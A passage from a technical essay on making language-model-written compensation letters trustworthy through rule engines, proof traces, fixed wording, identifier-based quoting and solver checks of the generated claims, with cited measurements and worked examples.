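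The digit check doesn't catch an added "not" or a number written as a word. The model can also swap two placeholders in the same sentence, so the passenger would read that the airline owes 150 euros and has offered a voucher worth 400. Asking for one value at a time prevents the swap. The model also can't adapt its sentence to a value it isn't given, so it might write "We have good news" about a sum of 0 euros. The rules should therefore indicate to the model whether the airline owes anything, but not how much.

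In free writing, the model receives all the facts and composes the letter itself. This usually produces the best prose, but the model may mix in what it learned in training. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) measured this in short texts about people and places, comparing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which wrote freely from a list of facts, with a program that used only rules. Another run of Llama checked the texts for unsupported additions. When the facts were true, it found them in 2.7 percent of the model's texts and 3.4 percent of the program's. When the names in the facts had been switched, so that the facts no longer matched the real world, the shares rose to 20.9 and 6.9 percent.

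The judge may have marked some faithful sentences as unsupported because they contradicted its training data. Such errors could explain the program's increase, but they can't easily explain why the model's increase was so much larger. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a current one would probably add less. The advice office will still face this risk when its rules change on 23 October 2027.

### From a proof trace to a reason

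A proof trace already contains the reasons for the decision. To make them readable, the office can store an explanation with each rule, which a lawyer writes once:

```
rule delay_threshold         Sturgeon (2009)
  if       delay_min >= 180
  then     long_delay = true
  explain  "Your plane arrived {delay} late. Passengers can claim
           compensation from a delay of three hours."
```

A program starts at the conclusion, follows the trace downwards and prints the explanation of each rule it reaches. It converts 220 minutes into "3 hours 40 minutes" and leaves out details the passenger doesn't need, such as the airport coordinates. "Band" is the office's own term, so the explanation of the distance rule should use "a flight of more than 1,500 km within the EU" instead.

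If a model words the reasons, the program can label each line of the trace and require every sentence to cite a label. Suppose P1 is the sum, P2 the distance band, P3 the long delay and P4 the finding on extraordinary circumstances. The model returns:

```
The airline owes you 400 euros.                        P1
Your plane reached Lisbon 3 hours 40 minutes late.     P3
A worn pump is not an extraordinary circumstance.      P4
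The airline has to pay within 14 days.                 (no label)
```

A program can reject the last sentence without understanding it, because nothing in the trace supports a deadline. It can also report that no sentence cites P2, so the letter doesn't explain why the sum is 400 euros and not 250. A staff member who doubts a sentence can look up the rule or document behind it. The labels don't prove that a sentence agrees with the line it cites. A sentence labelled P3 could still give the delay as four hours, and the finished text has to be checked to find that error.

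*Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system that writes clinical reports on psychiatric patients, applies a looser version of this requirement. It writes each report section by section, tells the model to use only verified evidence and passes on the sources, so that each major clinical or scientific statement can link to one. This requirement doesn't cover minor statements, and a payment deadline might look minor even though a passenger could plan around it.

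Before it writes a rejection, the system should evaluate all the conditions and list every one that failed or remains unknown, because an engine can stop as soon as it finds one false condition. Suppose a plane arrived two hours late after hitting a bird. The trace might record only that the delay was too short. If the passenger then proved that the delay was really three and a half hours, the office would have to send a second letter that mentioned the bird strike for the first time.

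### Printing source passages by number

Sometimes the best reason is a sentence from a document. The office could ask a model to quote the airline's letter, but models don't always copy exactly. In selection by identifier, the model returns only the number of a passage, and a program prints the passage. The program first splits the letter:

```
a1  The delay was caused by a technical fault.
a2  Our mechanics had to replace a worn hydraulic pump.
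a3  This was an extraordinary circumstance.
a4  As a gesture of goodwill, we offer you a voucher worth 150 euros.
```

The model receives this list with a question, such as "Which passage shows where the fault came from?", and answers "a2". A rule looks up a2 and prints the sentence word for word. If the model answers "a9", the rule refuses, because no such passage exists. (Constrained decoding can stop the model from producing "a9" in the first place.)

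The model can't invent or alter a quotation this way, but it can still choose a passage that doesn't answer the question or overlook one that does. Handschuh and colleagues regard this as an error of relevance, not of truth, and expect readers to notice it because they see the source's own words. Readers can notice a passage that doesn't fit, but if they see only the printed passages, they can't tell that a relevant one is missing.

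A passage can also mislead when it stands alone. The program should print "The airline writes:" before every passage from the letter, or the passenger might take a3 for the office's own view. It should also split documents so that each passage makes sense by itself. If a passage begins "This does not apply if", the reader needs the sentence before it to know what "This" refers to.

### Official terms in emergency alerts

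The clearest measurements of fixed wording come from projects at the October 2026 hackathon that also produced the invoice test. Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun these tests either. One team built a generator for civil-protection alerts with Apertus, an open Swiss language model. In one version, code built the alert with slots and locked the official term for the hazard. In the other, the model translated the alert freely. The team counted how often the official term and all the facts appeared word for word in 120 alerts:

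| Model | Free translation | Slots built by code |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 71% | 98% |

With slots, the small model did far better than the large model did without them, and the large model no longer had an advantage. An office that has to run a small model on its own computers could therefore gain a great deal from slots.

The test also failed translations that used a correct synonym, because the slots were meant to keep the wording unchanged. The 55 percent failure rate for the small model's free translations may therefore overstate how many were wrong. Requiring exact wording is sensible for an official warning, because people should recognise the term they have learned. In a letter about a flight, exact wording matters only for the sum and the legal terms. The alert system also used a weaker design than the St. Gallen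 one, since the model still saw the facts and code checked them afterwards.

The evidence on selection by identifier is thinner. A tool for finding out who really owns a company used the 8-billion-parameter model to cite numbered lines, which code then verified. It got all 14 cases right, but the team had no separate test set, and 14 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 81 percent. In another project, which removed identifying details from 537 court decisions, the small model found 76.4 percent of what it should have, and the large one found 89.4 percent. Code can guarantee that a selected passage is genuine, but finding all the right passages still depends on the model.

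### Reports in a fixed format

Some reports have to follow a technical standard so that other programs can read them. Phan, Chinthavali and colleagues (2026), in *POTracker*, studied reports of power outages in the United States, which arrive in many formats and have to be converted into one. They compared a model with 7 billion parameters, the same model after training on examples, and a rule-based converter. Two data scientists had written the converter's rules after studying 100 reports. The scores measure how similar 100 test reports were to reference versions, and the overall score is the average of the other two:

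| System | Text | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 28.85% | 3.56% | 16.20% |
| Rule-based conversion | 43.91% | 79.00% | 61.46% |
| POTracker (trained model) | 51.81% | 86.47% | 69.14% |

The untrained model had little chance of scoring well, because its prompt named the standard but included no example of a finished report. The trained model's lead over the rules is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 wrote both the reference versions and the training examples, so POTracker was trained to imitate the model whose reports counted as correct. Two experts rated a sample of these references at 4.03 out of 5 on average, so some of them were probably flawed. Four other ways of training the same model left it at about 16 percent. Something may have gone wrong in those runs, since hundreds of examples would normally teach a model at least the layout.

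A similarity score also doesn't measure how many reports a receiving program would accept. Phan and colleagues point out that a missing element or a changed order can make a report fail. If the advice office had to send its claims to an authority in a fixed format, it wouldn't need a model for this step. The engine's facts already have names and values, so a program could write them into the form exactly.

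### Templates and GPT-4 in speech therapy

A template system and a language model can also each write a report from the same data. *Automated Clinical Report Generation for Remote Cognitive Remediation* (Yongxin Zhou, Fabien Ringeval and François Portet, 2026) compares the two for patients who train their memory and attention at home. Speech therapists judged reports from a rule-based template system and from GPT-4. According to PulseAugur's *LLMs and templates offer trade-offs for AI clinical report generation*, the templates were more reliable and easier to trace, and GPT-4 wrote more concisely.

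The comparison is fair in one important respect, because neither system had to extract the data from free text. But PulseAugur's summary gives no scores, so it indicates only the direction of the difference, not its size. GPT-4's reports may have been "more concise" because they expressed the same content in fewer words, which is an advantage, or because they left something out. The radiology readers found GPT-4's reports too detailed, so the length of its reports probably depends more on the prompt and the task than on the model.

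### Letting a model write the wording rules

People used to write templates by hand, which limited how varied the texts could be. A language model can write them in advance, so no model has to run when the office produces a letter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a model write rules in Python for turning data into text. The resulting texts scored higher on two automatic measures of quality than those the same model wrote directly. However, the system needed more than 113,000 rules for one dataset, far too many for anyone to review.

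Lango and Dušek's later system writes short programs instead, with 168 lines on average. Several model calls divide the work:

1. One writes test cases until at least three cover every type of fact.
2. Another designs the program and lists the functions it needs.
3. A third writes the functions one by one.
4. A fourth runs the program on the tests and judges whether each sentence expresses the facts correctly.
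5. A fifth examines the failures and sends either single functions or the whole design back for revision.

Six specialists then read 100 texts from each system. They found no hallucinations in the program's output, which puts its true hallucination rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Llama 3.3 wrote major hallucinations in 5 of its 100 texts and minor ones, such as misspelt names, in 7. Each system left out facts in 6 texts, so the rules did not prevent omissions.

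The program's omissions were easy to repair, though. Two software engineers corrected all of them by hand, almost always within five minutes. In another test, they had to find the line of code that produced one highlighted word in each of 25 texts. They succeeded every time, in 9.6 seconds on average. A program of this kind therefore links text to rules automatically, while a model that writes freely has to be asked for the link and may cite the wrong line.

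In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, Simonazzi and Dal Palù (2026) have models draft rules for a person to check. One model writes example sentences, another works out the pattern behind them, and a third turns the pattern into Prolog rules. The models derived from "for five years" and "since 2010" that English uses "for" with a duration and "since" with a starting point. A set of rules cost about two cents. Reviewers removed drafts that were too general or inconsistent. Simonazzi and Dal Palù report that the output became more varied, but they don't measure its quality or the time they saved, so the paper mainly shows that the method is possible.

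This approach would suit the advice office. A model could draft three versions of each of five sentences, and a lawyer could approve all 15. A program could then combine them into 3⁵ = 243 different letters. The lawyer would still have to read some complete letters, because sentences that are correct separately can be wrong when combined. For example, "It was worn" refers to the pump after one sentence and to the aircraft after another.

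### What control costs

Fixed wording can sound stiff and is repetitive. The six specialists found awkward or ungrammatical language in 19 of the program's texts and 22 of Llama's, so rule-written prose isn't always worse. But when the facts had switched names, the judging model accepted the grammar of only 51.7 percent of the program's texts and 81.8 percent of Llama's. Part of the loss came from dates in a format the programs weren't written to handle. Repetition matters less for the office than for a newspaper, since each passenger normally receives only one letter.

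Selecting passages by identifier is more limited, because it can't combine them. For example, no single passage in the airline's letter gives the length of the delay. The system loses nothing when a rule can derive the combined statement, as it can here. But no rule can summarise a dispute that runs through ten letters, so the office would have to let a model write the summary freely and then check it.

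Omissions are more dangerous because every sentence in the report can be true. Suppose the passenger receives this letter:

```
The airline owes you 400 euros.
It has offered you a voucher worth 150 euros.
```

Both statements are correct and have a source. The passenger could still expect to receive 550 euros, because the letter omits the airline's refusal to pay. Placeholders and labels would not prevent this mistake, since they control only what the letter contains. The rule "state_refusal" does prevent it, but only if someone foresaw the need for the rule and wrote it.

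The same problem occurs in medicine. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) describes "template collapse", in which programs that write reports directly from CT scans reproduce the usual sentences about healthy organs but miss the disease. The study's system first predicts a list of findings, then has a language model write the report from it, much as a hybrid passes the engine's conclusions to its language model. In *Automated radiology report generation*, Huang, Islam and colleagues (2026) also name missed abnormalities among the main risks and warn that a report's similarity to a reference text does not fully measure its correctness. For example, if a 100-word letter loses only its seven-word sentence about a refusal, it still contains 93 percent of the original words.

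The office therefore lets rules derive a list of required statements, each with a label, before the model writes anything. F1 is the airline's refusal, F2 its offer of a voucher, and a2 the passage about the pump. The letter for the flight case then reads:

```
The airline owes you 400 euros in compensation.           P1
So far, it has refused to pay.                            F1
Your plane reached Lisbon 3 hours 40 minutes late, and
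passengers can claim from a delay of three hours.         P3
For a flight of more than 1,500 km within the EU, the
sum is 400 euros.                                         P2
The airline calls the fault extraordinary, but it also
writes: "Our mechanics had to replace a worn hydraulic
pump." Replacing worn parts is a normal part of running
an airline.                                               P4, a2
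The airline has offered you a voucher worth 150 euros,
which is less than it owes you.                           F2, P1
```

The program inserted the sums, the length of the delay and the quotation. The model wrote the words around them, any of which could still change the meaning.

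## Checking generated text against the rules

One added "not" in the passenger's letter would reverse the decision, so the office checks the finished text before anyone sends it:

1. Split the text into claims that each make sense alone.
2. Translate each claim into a statement about the fields in the rule base.
3. Let the engine or a solver test the statement against the facts and rules of the case.
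4. Accept the claim, have the model repair it, withhold it or pass it to a person.

Only the third step is exact. A language model usually carries out the first two, so it can misread the letter while checking it.

### One false sentence

Suppose the model writes, "You are owed 250 euros because the delay was under four hours." The error is plausible, because the model may have mixed up the 250-euro band with the rule that lets airlines halve 600 euros for delays under four hours. The sentence contains three claims:

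```
c1   compensation_eur = 250
c2   delay_min < 240
c3   c2 is a reason for c1
```

Claim c2 is true because 220 is less than 240. Claim c1 contradicts the engine's result of 400 euros only if the rule base states that each case has exactly one sum. Without that rule, a solver would find no contradiction between the airline owing 250 euros and owing 400 euros.

A program that splits the sentence at "because" and tests each half will miss claim c3, the link between them. A simple test for the link is to accept a reason only if the proof trace uses it. The trace for the sum uses the distance, the delay of at least 180 minutes and the worn pump, but no four-hour limit, so c3 has no support. A stricter test that required the reason to be enough for the conclusion by itself would wrongly reject "The airline owes you 400 euros because the flight was longer than 1,500 km", a fair explanation that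 leaves out the delay.

The whole sentence has to go back to the model. If a program only replaced 250 with 400, the passenger would read the right sum with a false reason for it.

### Contradicted, unsupported and untranslatable claims

A claim is supported if it follows from all the facts and rules of the case, contradicted if its opposite follows, and unsupported if neither follows. A claim is untranslatable if the rule base has no field that could express it.

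| Result | Example | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Your plane arrived more than three hours late." | 220 is more than 180 | accept |
| Contradicted | "The airline owes you 250 euros." | the engine derived 400 | repair |
| Unsupported | "The airline took all reasonable measures." | the field exists, but its value is unknown | withhold |
| Untranslatable | "The airline has to pay within 14 days." | no field for a deadline | pass to a person |

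A checker with a closed-world assumption would treat unsupported claims as contradicted. It would reject the same sentences but give the model worse instructions. The program can give the correct value for a contradicted claim, but can only ask the model to leave out an unsupported one. If the model is told that an unsupported claim is false, it may write the opposite, which is also unsupported.

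Claims that a program can't translate into the rules' terms are the most dangerous if it skips them. Many are harmless, such as "We hope this helps", but an invented deadline is not. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may find the student's claim valid.

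### HAIMEDA and checks by type of detail

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that avoids translating most sentences into logic. Developed at the University of Bamberg, it helps an expert write reports on damaged medical devices. It runs on the expert's own computer because confidentiality duties prevent the expert from sending case files to an outside company.

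Before the model writes, rules check that the input is sufficient. For one kind of passage, the input must include either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party concerned. After the model has written, the program compares the text with the source material to find details that appear only in the text, which the model may have invented, and details that appear only in the source, which it omitted.

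The checking method depends on the type of detail. Suppose the source contains the identifier BF-1HTJ0 and the date 2024-11-03, and the report has BF-1HTJO and 03.11.2024. Pattern matching accepts the date because only its format changed, and flags the identifier because the letter O replaced a zero. For whole statements, the program combines five measures of similarity, some based on shared words and some on numerical representations of meaning. Similarity alone could miss a wrong amount in the flight letter, because "The airline owes you 250 euros" and "The airline owes you 400 euros" are almost the same sentence. The number check catches that error, but the similarity scores would have to catch an added "not".

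| Detail | Method | Inventions found | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Each component had 100 test runs on a mix of correct statements, altered statements and texts with missing information. Even if all 100 had contained invented information, the true detection rate for dates, numbers and identifiers could be anywhere from about 75 to 89 percent.

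Sigloch and Benzmüller give no false-alarm rate, although they also tested correct statements. Without one, nobody can tell how useful the 72 percent detection rate is, because a program that flagged every statement would detect 100 percent of the inventions. If 5 of 100 statements were inventions and the check wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct ones, it would find 3 or 4 inventions and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

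*Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch, 2025) reports that an expert needed 30 percent less time for a whole report with HAIMEDA. Writing fell from 6 hours to 3 and research from 3 to 2, but the final review rose from 1 hour to 2, so automatic checking did not shorten the human check. These are averages of three reports with the system and three without, all by the same expert, who had also helped to develop it. The expert rated the system's checks of dates and numbers at 4.5 out of 5 and its checks of statements at 2.5.

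### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a service that translates both the policy and the answer into logic. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. A program splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each into variables and rules.
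2. The program merges variables that mean the same thing and joins the rules into one policy model.
3. Automatic checks look for contradictory rules and unused variables. People can read the rules in structured English, correct them and run test cases.
4. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the answer into premises and conclusions.
5. A solver compares the three translations by meaning, so different formulas count as equal if they are logically equivalent. By default all three must agree, or the result is "translation ambiguous".
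6. The solver tests each conclusion against the policy.

The service calls a supported conclusion "valid", a contradicted one "invalid" and an unsupported one "satisfiable". If the premises contradict the policy, the result is "impossible".

The result for the false sentence about 250 euros depends on the premises. If the only premise is that the delay was under four hours, the claim is satisfiable, since a passenger on a 1,000 km flight could receive 250 euros. Once the office adds the distance, the arrival times and the worn pump as premises, the claim is invalid. An office that sent only the letter to such a service would get the weaker result, "satisfiable".

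An and colleagues use an invented park to show what a solver can add. Admission costs 50 dollars, or 37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent, so a senior pays 35.75 dollars in the low season. A chatbot tells a senior with 35.40 dollars that this is not enough. But visitors may pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits limits the discount to 25 percent but still lowers the total to 35.34 dollars. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer. Newer models might well find it too, but a solver searches such combinations systematically.

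According to AWS, the service reports findings but doesn't block anything. The customer has to write the program that reads a finding and stops the answer.

### What 99 percent measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure most likely corresponds to what An and colleagues call soundness, because the share of correct verdicts in their main test was only 42.4 percent. Soundness counts wrong approvals among all decisions:

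$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%$$

An and colleagues acknowledge that a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent, and they also report how many correct answers the system they tested confirmed. They used 563 answers to questions about policy documents and ran each through the system three times. In the 1,131 decisions about correct answers, the system confirmed the answer 169 times and left it unconfirmed 962 times, or 85 percent of the time. It also approved answers in 10 of the 558 decisions where the answer should have failed, so about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

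| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language model as judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

Much of Amazon's high soundness comes from approving little. Amazon's system gave 179 approvals, 10 of them wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 671, and a random 179 of those would include about 13 wrong ones, a difference that chance could explain. LINC, which takes a majority vote over solver results, gave only one wrong approval but produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 runs. With logic, a person can also check the rules behind a verdict because the solver lists them, an advantage these numbers don't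 measure.

Nobody had corrected the policy models in this test. For an airline's refund policy, An and colleagues compared an automatic version with one that a person had revised for several hours. The revision raised the share of correct answers confirmed from 25 to 45.5 percent and cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0 of 18. With only 18 cases, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15 percent, and some of the test cases had already been used in the revision. One fault in the automatic version was typical of legal texts. The policy denied refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, but a later section made an exception for passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The automatic version treated both as strict rules, so it returned "impossible" for a correct answer about such a passenger.

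Even after revision, the system failed to confirm more than half of the correct answers. That is tolerable when a person handles the unconfirmed answers, as in the advice office, but it would overwhelm the staff of a large call centre.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A solver is sound if everything it proves follows from the formulas it received. It receives only the formulas, not the letter, so even a better solver couldn't detect an error in the translation. Suppose the letter contains "up to 400 euros" and the translating model turns this into "compensation_eur = 400". The solver correctly proves the formula, so the program approves a sentence that presents a fixed sum as a maximum.

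Comparing several translations removes errors that the models don't share. With a single translation, Amazon's system approved 27 of the 558 wrong answers, about 4.8 percent. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would approve about one wrong answer in 9,000. In the test, all three approved 10 of the 558. The models must often have made the same mistake, or the policy model they all relied on was wrong.

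Translating the same text several times can also reveal that its wording is unclear, as it did for the AI Act when the drafts disagreed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses repeated translation to find unclear wording in requirements for medical devices.

When translations of a sentence into a formula disagree, taking the most common one is risky. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested this on AWS security rules and found that the most common formula was unsafe in 5 of the 20 cases that experts judged. They propose aiming for a translation that errs in a known direction. A formula used to approve text should be at least as strict as the sentence, so that whatever satisfies the formula also makes the sentence true.

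The flight letter could contain the sentence "Your plane was nearly four hours late." Three models might translate it in three ways, from strictest to loosest:

```
A   230 <= delay_min < 240
B   210 <= delay_min < 240
C   delay_min >= 180
```

With C, the check would approve the sentence for a plane that was 185 minutes late. The method of Acar and Goldweber starts with the strictest formula and loosens it one step at a time. For each step, a solver works out which cases the looser formula adds. Going from A to B adds

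$$B \wedge \neg A = \text{delays from 210 to 229 minutes}$$

and a language model answers whether those cases still fit the sentence. If it answers yes, the search moves on to C, which adds delays of 180 to 209 minutes and of four hours or more. These don't fit, so the search stops at B, and the flight's 220 minutes pass the check.

A wrong "no" from the language model leaves the formula too strict, so the check may hold back a true sentence. Only a wrong "yes" can let a false sentence through. Acar and Goldweber proved that the method is safe as long as the model never gives a wrong "yes", and had a computer check the proof.

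The model does make such mistakes. The method chose no unsafe formula in the 20 judged cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent. Among 152 further statements, the researchers found 3 unsafe formulas, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged. The step-by-step questions seem to help. When the same model instead judged each whole formula against the sentence, it chose an unsafe formula in 5 of the 20 cases and rejected every formula in another 6.

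### Repair with a limit

If a claim fails the check, the program can ask the model to try again. Handschuh and colleagues use the same loop as for drafted rules. Each new request includes the faulty text and a description of the fault, and the loop ends when it reaches a limit on attempts, or earlier if a fault recurs.

The office can state one fault at a time. With a limit of three attempts, the false sentence might develop like this:

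| Attempt | Sentence | Fault that the program states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You are owed 250 euros because the delay was under four hours." | The sum is 400 euros, not 250. |
| 2 | "You are owed 400 euros because the delay was under four hours." | The four-hour limit is not a reason for this sum. Use the distance: over 1,500 km within the EU. |
| 3 | "You are owed 400 euros because the flight was over 1,500 km within the EU." | none |

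Stating both faults in one message would take one fewer model call, but separate messages make it easy to see whether each one worked. Rules that models wrote themselves also improved more when the message included the fix. If the second attempt had still contained 250 euros, the program would have stopped and used a fixed template.

Some faults call for a different response. Handschuh and colleagues distinguish six kinds:

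| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | ask again with the problem stated, up to the limit |
| Statement without a source | reject the statement and store the reason |
| Forbidden action | refuse it and give the model the reason |
| Missing parts | list what is missing and treat the result as unknown |
| Failed call | stop, and never count it as an unclear answer |
| Plausible but wrong | none, because the check does not notice it |

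The program also must not silently correct the model's output. If the model answers "ja" where the format requires "yes", converting the answer would be a guess. This rule keeps programmers from adding less obvious guesses later, though it seems too strict for a case this obvious.

Two older findings, summarised by Handschuh and colleagues, form part of the case for outside feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models became less accurate when they corrected themselves without outside information. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they stopped the model once its answer was right, using information a real system wouldn't have. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) used a sound validator to check a model's plans and return the errors. In one planning domain, the share of plans that worked rose from about 12 to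 82 percent.

Both results come from models that are long out of date. Current models check much of their own reasoning as they write, so self-correction may do less harm today. A validator may also help less when more first attempts succeed. And a planning validator receives plans already written in a formal language, while a system that checks letters must first translate them into one, and that translation can fail.

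Later results still support the use of specific outside feedback. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, concrete counterexamples from a solver were the strongest signal for repairing answers. An and colleagues let a model revise its answers about the policies of six businesses. The share of answers that Amazon's system found valid rose from 9 to 46 percent in three rounds. Within five rounds, the model repaired 83 percent of contradicted answers and 69 percent of those that lacked a condition. Successful repairs took one to three rounds on average, so a limit of three attempts loses few repairs.

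Rewording helped much less when the translation was the problem. Only 40 percent of untranslatable answers and 25 percent of ambiguous ones became valid. In these cases the rule base often lacks a field or has two fields with overlapping meanings, so an engineer should correct the vocabulary.

Each retry also increases the chance that an error passes the check. If a wrong draft passes 2 percent of the time and attempts are independent, a model that never writes a correct draft will still pass within three attempts about 6 percent of the time. In a second experiment, with up to ten rounds of revision, another judge rejected 43 percent of the answers that Amazon's system had finally approved. That judge is very strict, so many of the rejected answers may have been correct. Amazon's system resisted repeated attempts better than some other methods. For 14 questions that the documents could not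 answer, it approved one revised answer, while a panel of model judges approved nine and another method approved all 14.

### Reading the finished letter back

Claim-by-claim checking starts from the text, so it cannot notice a missing sentence. Handschuh and colleagues describe a check that starts from the facts instead. A second reader, usually another language model, sees only the finished letter and fills in a list of fields. Rules then compare its answers with what the letter should state:

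| Field | The letter should state | Read from a faulty letter |
|---|---|---|
| compensation | 400 euros | 150 euros |
| voucher | 150 euros | 400 euros |
| airline's position | refuses to pay | not stated |

This faulty letter swaps the two sums and omits the refusal. A search for "400 euros" would not detect an error, because both sums appear in the text. The model that reads the letter must not be given the intended facts, or it may repeat them instead of reporting what the letter contains. It should also be a different model from the writer, or at least use a different prompt, because a copy of the writer could misread its own sentence in the same way.

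At the October 2026 hackathon, one team added a second checking model, with 70 billion parameters, to a system that writes instructions. The number of instructions with a changed meaning fell from about 96 to about 4 out of 2,078, or from 4.6 to 0.2 percent. Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun this test and don't mention how many correct instructions the added model rejected.

Reading the letter back into fields can also miss errors. For example, it would miss an added promise of payment within 14 days, because no field covers that promise. Claim-by-claim checking catches the addition, so the office needs both checks.

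### The strictest verdict and its price

The office now has several checks, which may disagree. It can apply the strictest verdict, as in the test with invoices, and count a failed check as "hold".

Adding a check can only make the result stricter, so false alarms accumulate. If check $i$ wrongly stops a share $f_i$ of correct letters, and the checks err independently, the share of correct letters that the office holds is

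$$F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

Four checks with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent each would hold 7.8 percent of correct letters, and ten would hold 18 percent.

Whether another check is worth adding depends on how often the letters are wrong. Suppose the office sends letters without a person reading each one and, as assumed earlier, a wrong letter costs 400 euros and a staff member's check costs 20. If 1 percent of letters are wrong and a new check catches 72 percent of them, it pays for itself as long as it stops fewer than about 14 percent of correct letters. If a better model gets only 0.1 percent of letters wrong, that limit falls to about 1.4 percent. As the model improves, the checks therefore have to stop fewer correct letters, or the office should remove some of them.

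Handschuh and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the rules' verdict stands if the model call fails. It suits an office that can't hold back every letter during an outage. The strictest verdict is the wrong choice where caution does harm, such as when a system holds back an emergency call.

The correct letter for the flight case contains about ten claims. Nine pass, including the sum, the delay, the airline's refusal and the quotation about the pump. The tenth, "Replacing worn parts is a normal part of running an airline," is true and explains the Court's ruling. But no field expresses it, so the program marks it "untranslatable", and the strictest verdict for the whole letter is "hold". A lawyer can approve the sentence once and store it as the fixed explanation of the rule on extraordinary circumstances. The program then only has to compare the wording, and the next letter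 about a worn part passes.

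## Testing the whole system and keeping it correct

The office can learn little about the next thousand letters from one correct letter about a hydraulic pump. To estimate how many will be wrong, it needs to test the whole system on past claims for which a lawyer has already worked out the right answer. It then repeats the test, each time replacing one part of the system with correct work done by hand. Any errors that remain must come from the other parts.

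### One complete test and three partial tests

Suppose the office has 1,000 such claims. It scores the drafts before a staff member reads them, because otherwise the test would also measure the staff. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Test | The system does | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | reading, rules, writing | 905 | 35 | 60 |
| Correct facts, real rules | rules | 970 | 10 | 20 |
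| Real documents, real rules | reading, rules | 914 | 26 | 60 |
| Correct conclusions, real writer | writing | 970 | 10 | none |

Even when the facts are correct, 20 claims stay undecided because the documents lack a needed fact or no rule covers the cause. The writer gets only the other 980. For simplicity, we assume the model repairs every draft that the automatic checks stop.

The partial tests help locate faults, but their error counts don't add up to the 35 wrong letters. The rules gave wrong results for 10 claims when staff entered the facts, but caused only 8 of the wrong letters. In the other two claims, the model failed to find a fact, so the engine returned "unknown" and the faulty rule never produced a sum. An engineer who subtracted 10 from 26 would attribute 16 errors to reading instead of the correct 18.

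The office therefore traces each wrong letter separately:

1. If the engine's conclusion was right, the fault lies in the wording.
2. If it was wrong, a staff member enters the correct facts and runs the engine again.
3. If the new conclusion is right, the model misread a document. If it is still wrong, a rule is at fault.

| Fault | Wrong letters | Sum too low | Sum too high | Right sum, misleading text |
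|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Rules | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 21 | 8 | 6 |

All eight rule errors occurred because the rule base measured the distance to the connecting airport instead of the final destination. For a trip from Vienna to Lisbon with a change in Frankfurt, it measured the distance to Frankfurt, about 620 km, and awarded 250 euros. The Court of Justice ruled in Bossen (2017) that the distance to the final destination counts, and the revised regulation has the same rule (Council of the EU, 2026). One correction fixes all eight letters. The 18 reading errors may have 18 different causes, so they will take longer to reduce.

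Two errors can also cancel out. If the model misread a delay of 180 minutes as 181 and the rule wrongly required more than 180, the passenger would still get the right sum. The office can catch some of these cases by comparing the facts in the proof trace, not just the final sums, with what the staff entered.

### Measures for the whole system

No single percentage describes these results well:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
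|---|---|---|
| Whole-case accuracy | correct letters as a share of all claims | 905 of 1,000, or 90.5% |
| Accuracy when decided | correct letters as a share of all letters | 905 of 940, or 96.3% |
| Share left undecided | claims that go to a person | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
| Errors by harm | wrong letters, sorted by what they cost and whom | 21 too low, 8 too high, 6 misleading |
| False alarms | claims sent to a person although correct facts would have settled them | 40 of 980, or 4.1% |
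| Agreement on repeated runs | claims with the same result in all of five runs | 965 of 1,000, or 96.5% |
| Cost per decided case | all running costs divided by the claims the system decided | 1.33 euros |

Accuracy on decided claims is easy to inflate, since a system that passes every difficult claim to the staff can score close to 100 percent. It should always be reported with the share of claims left undecided.

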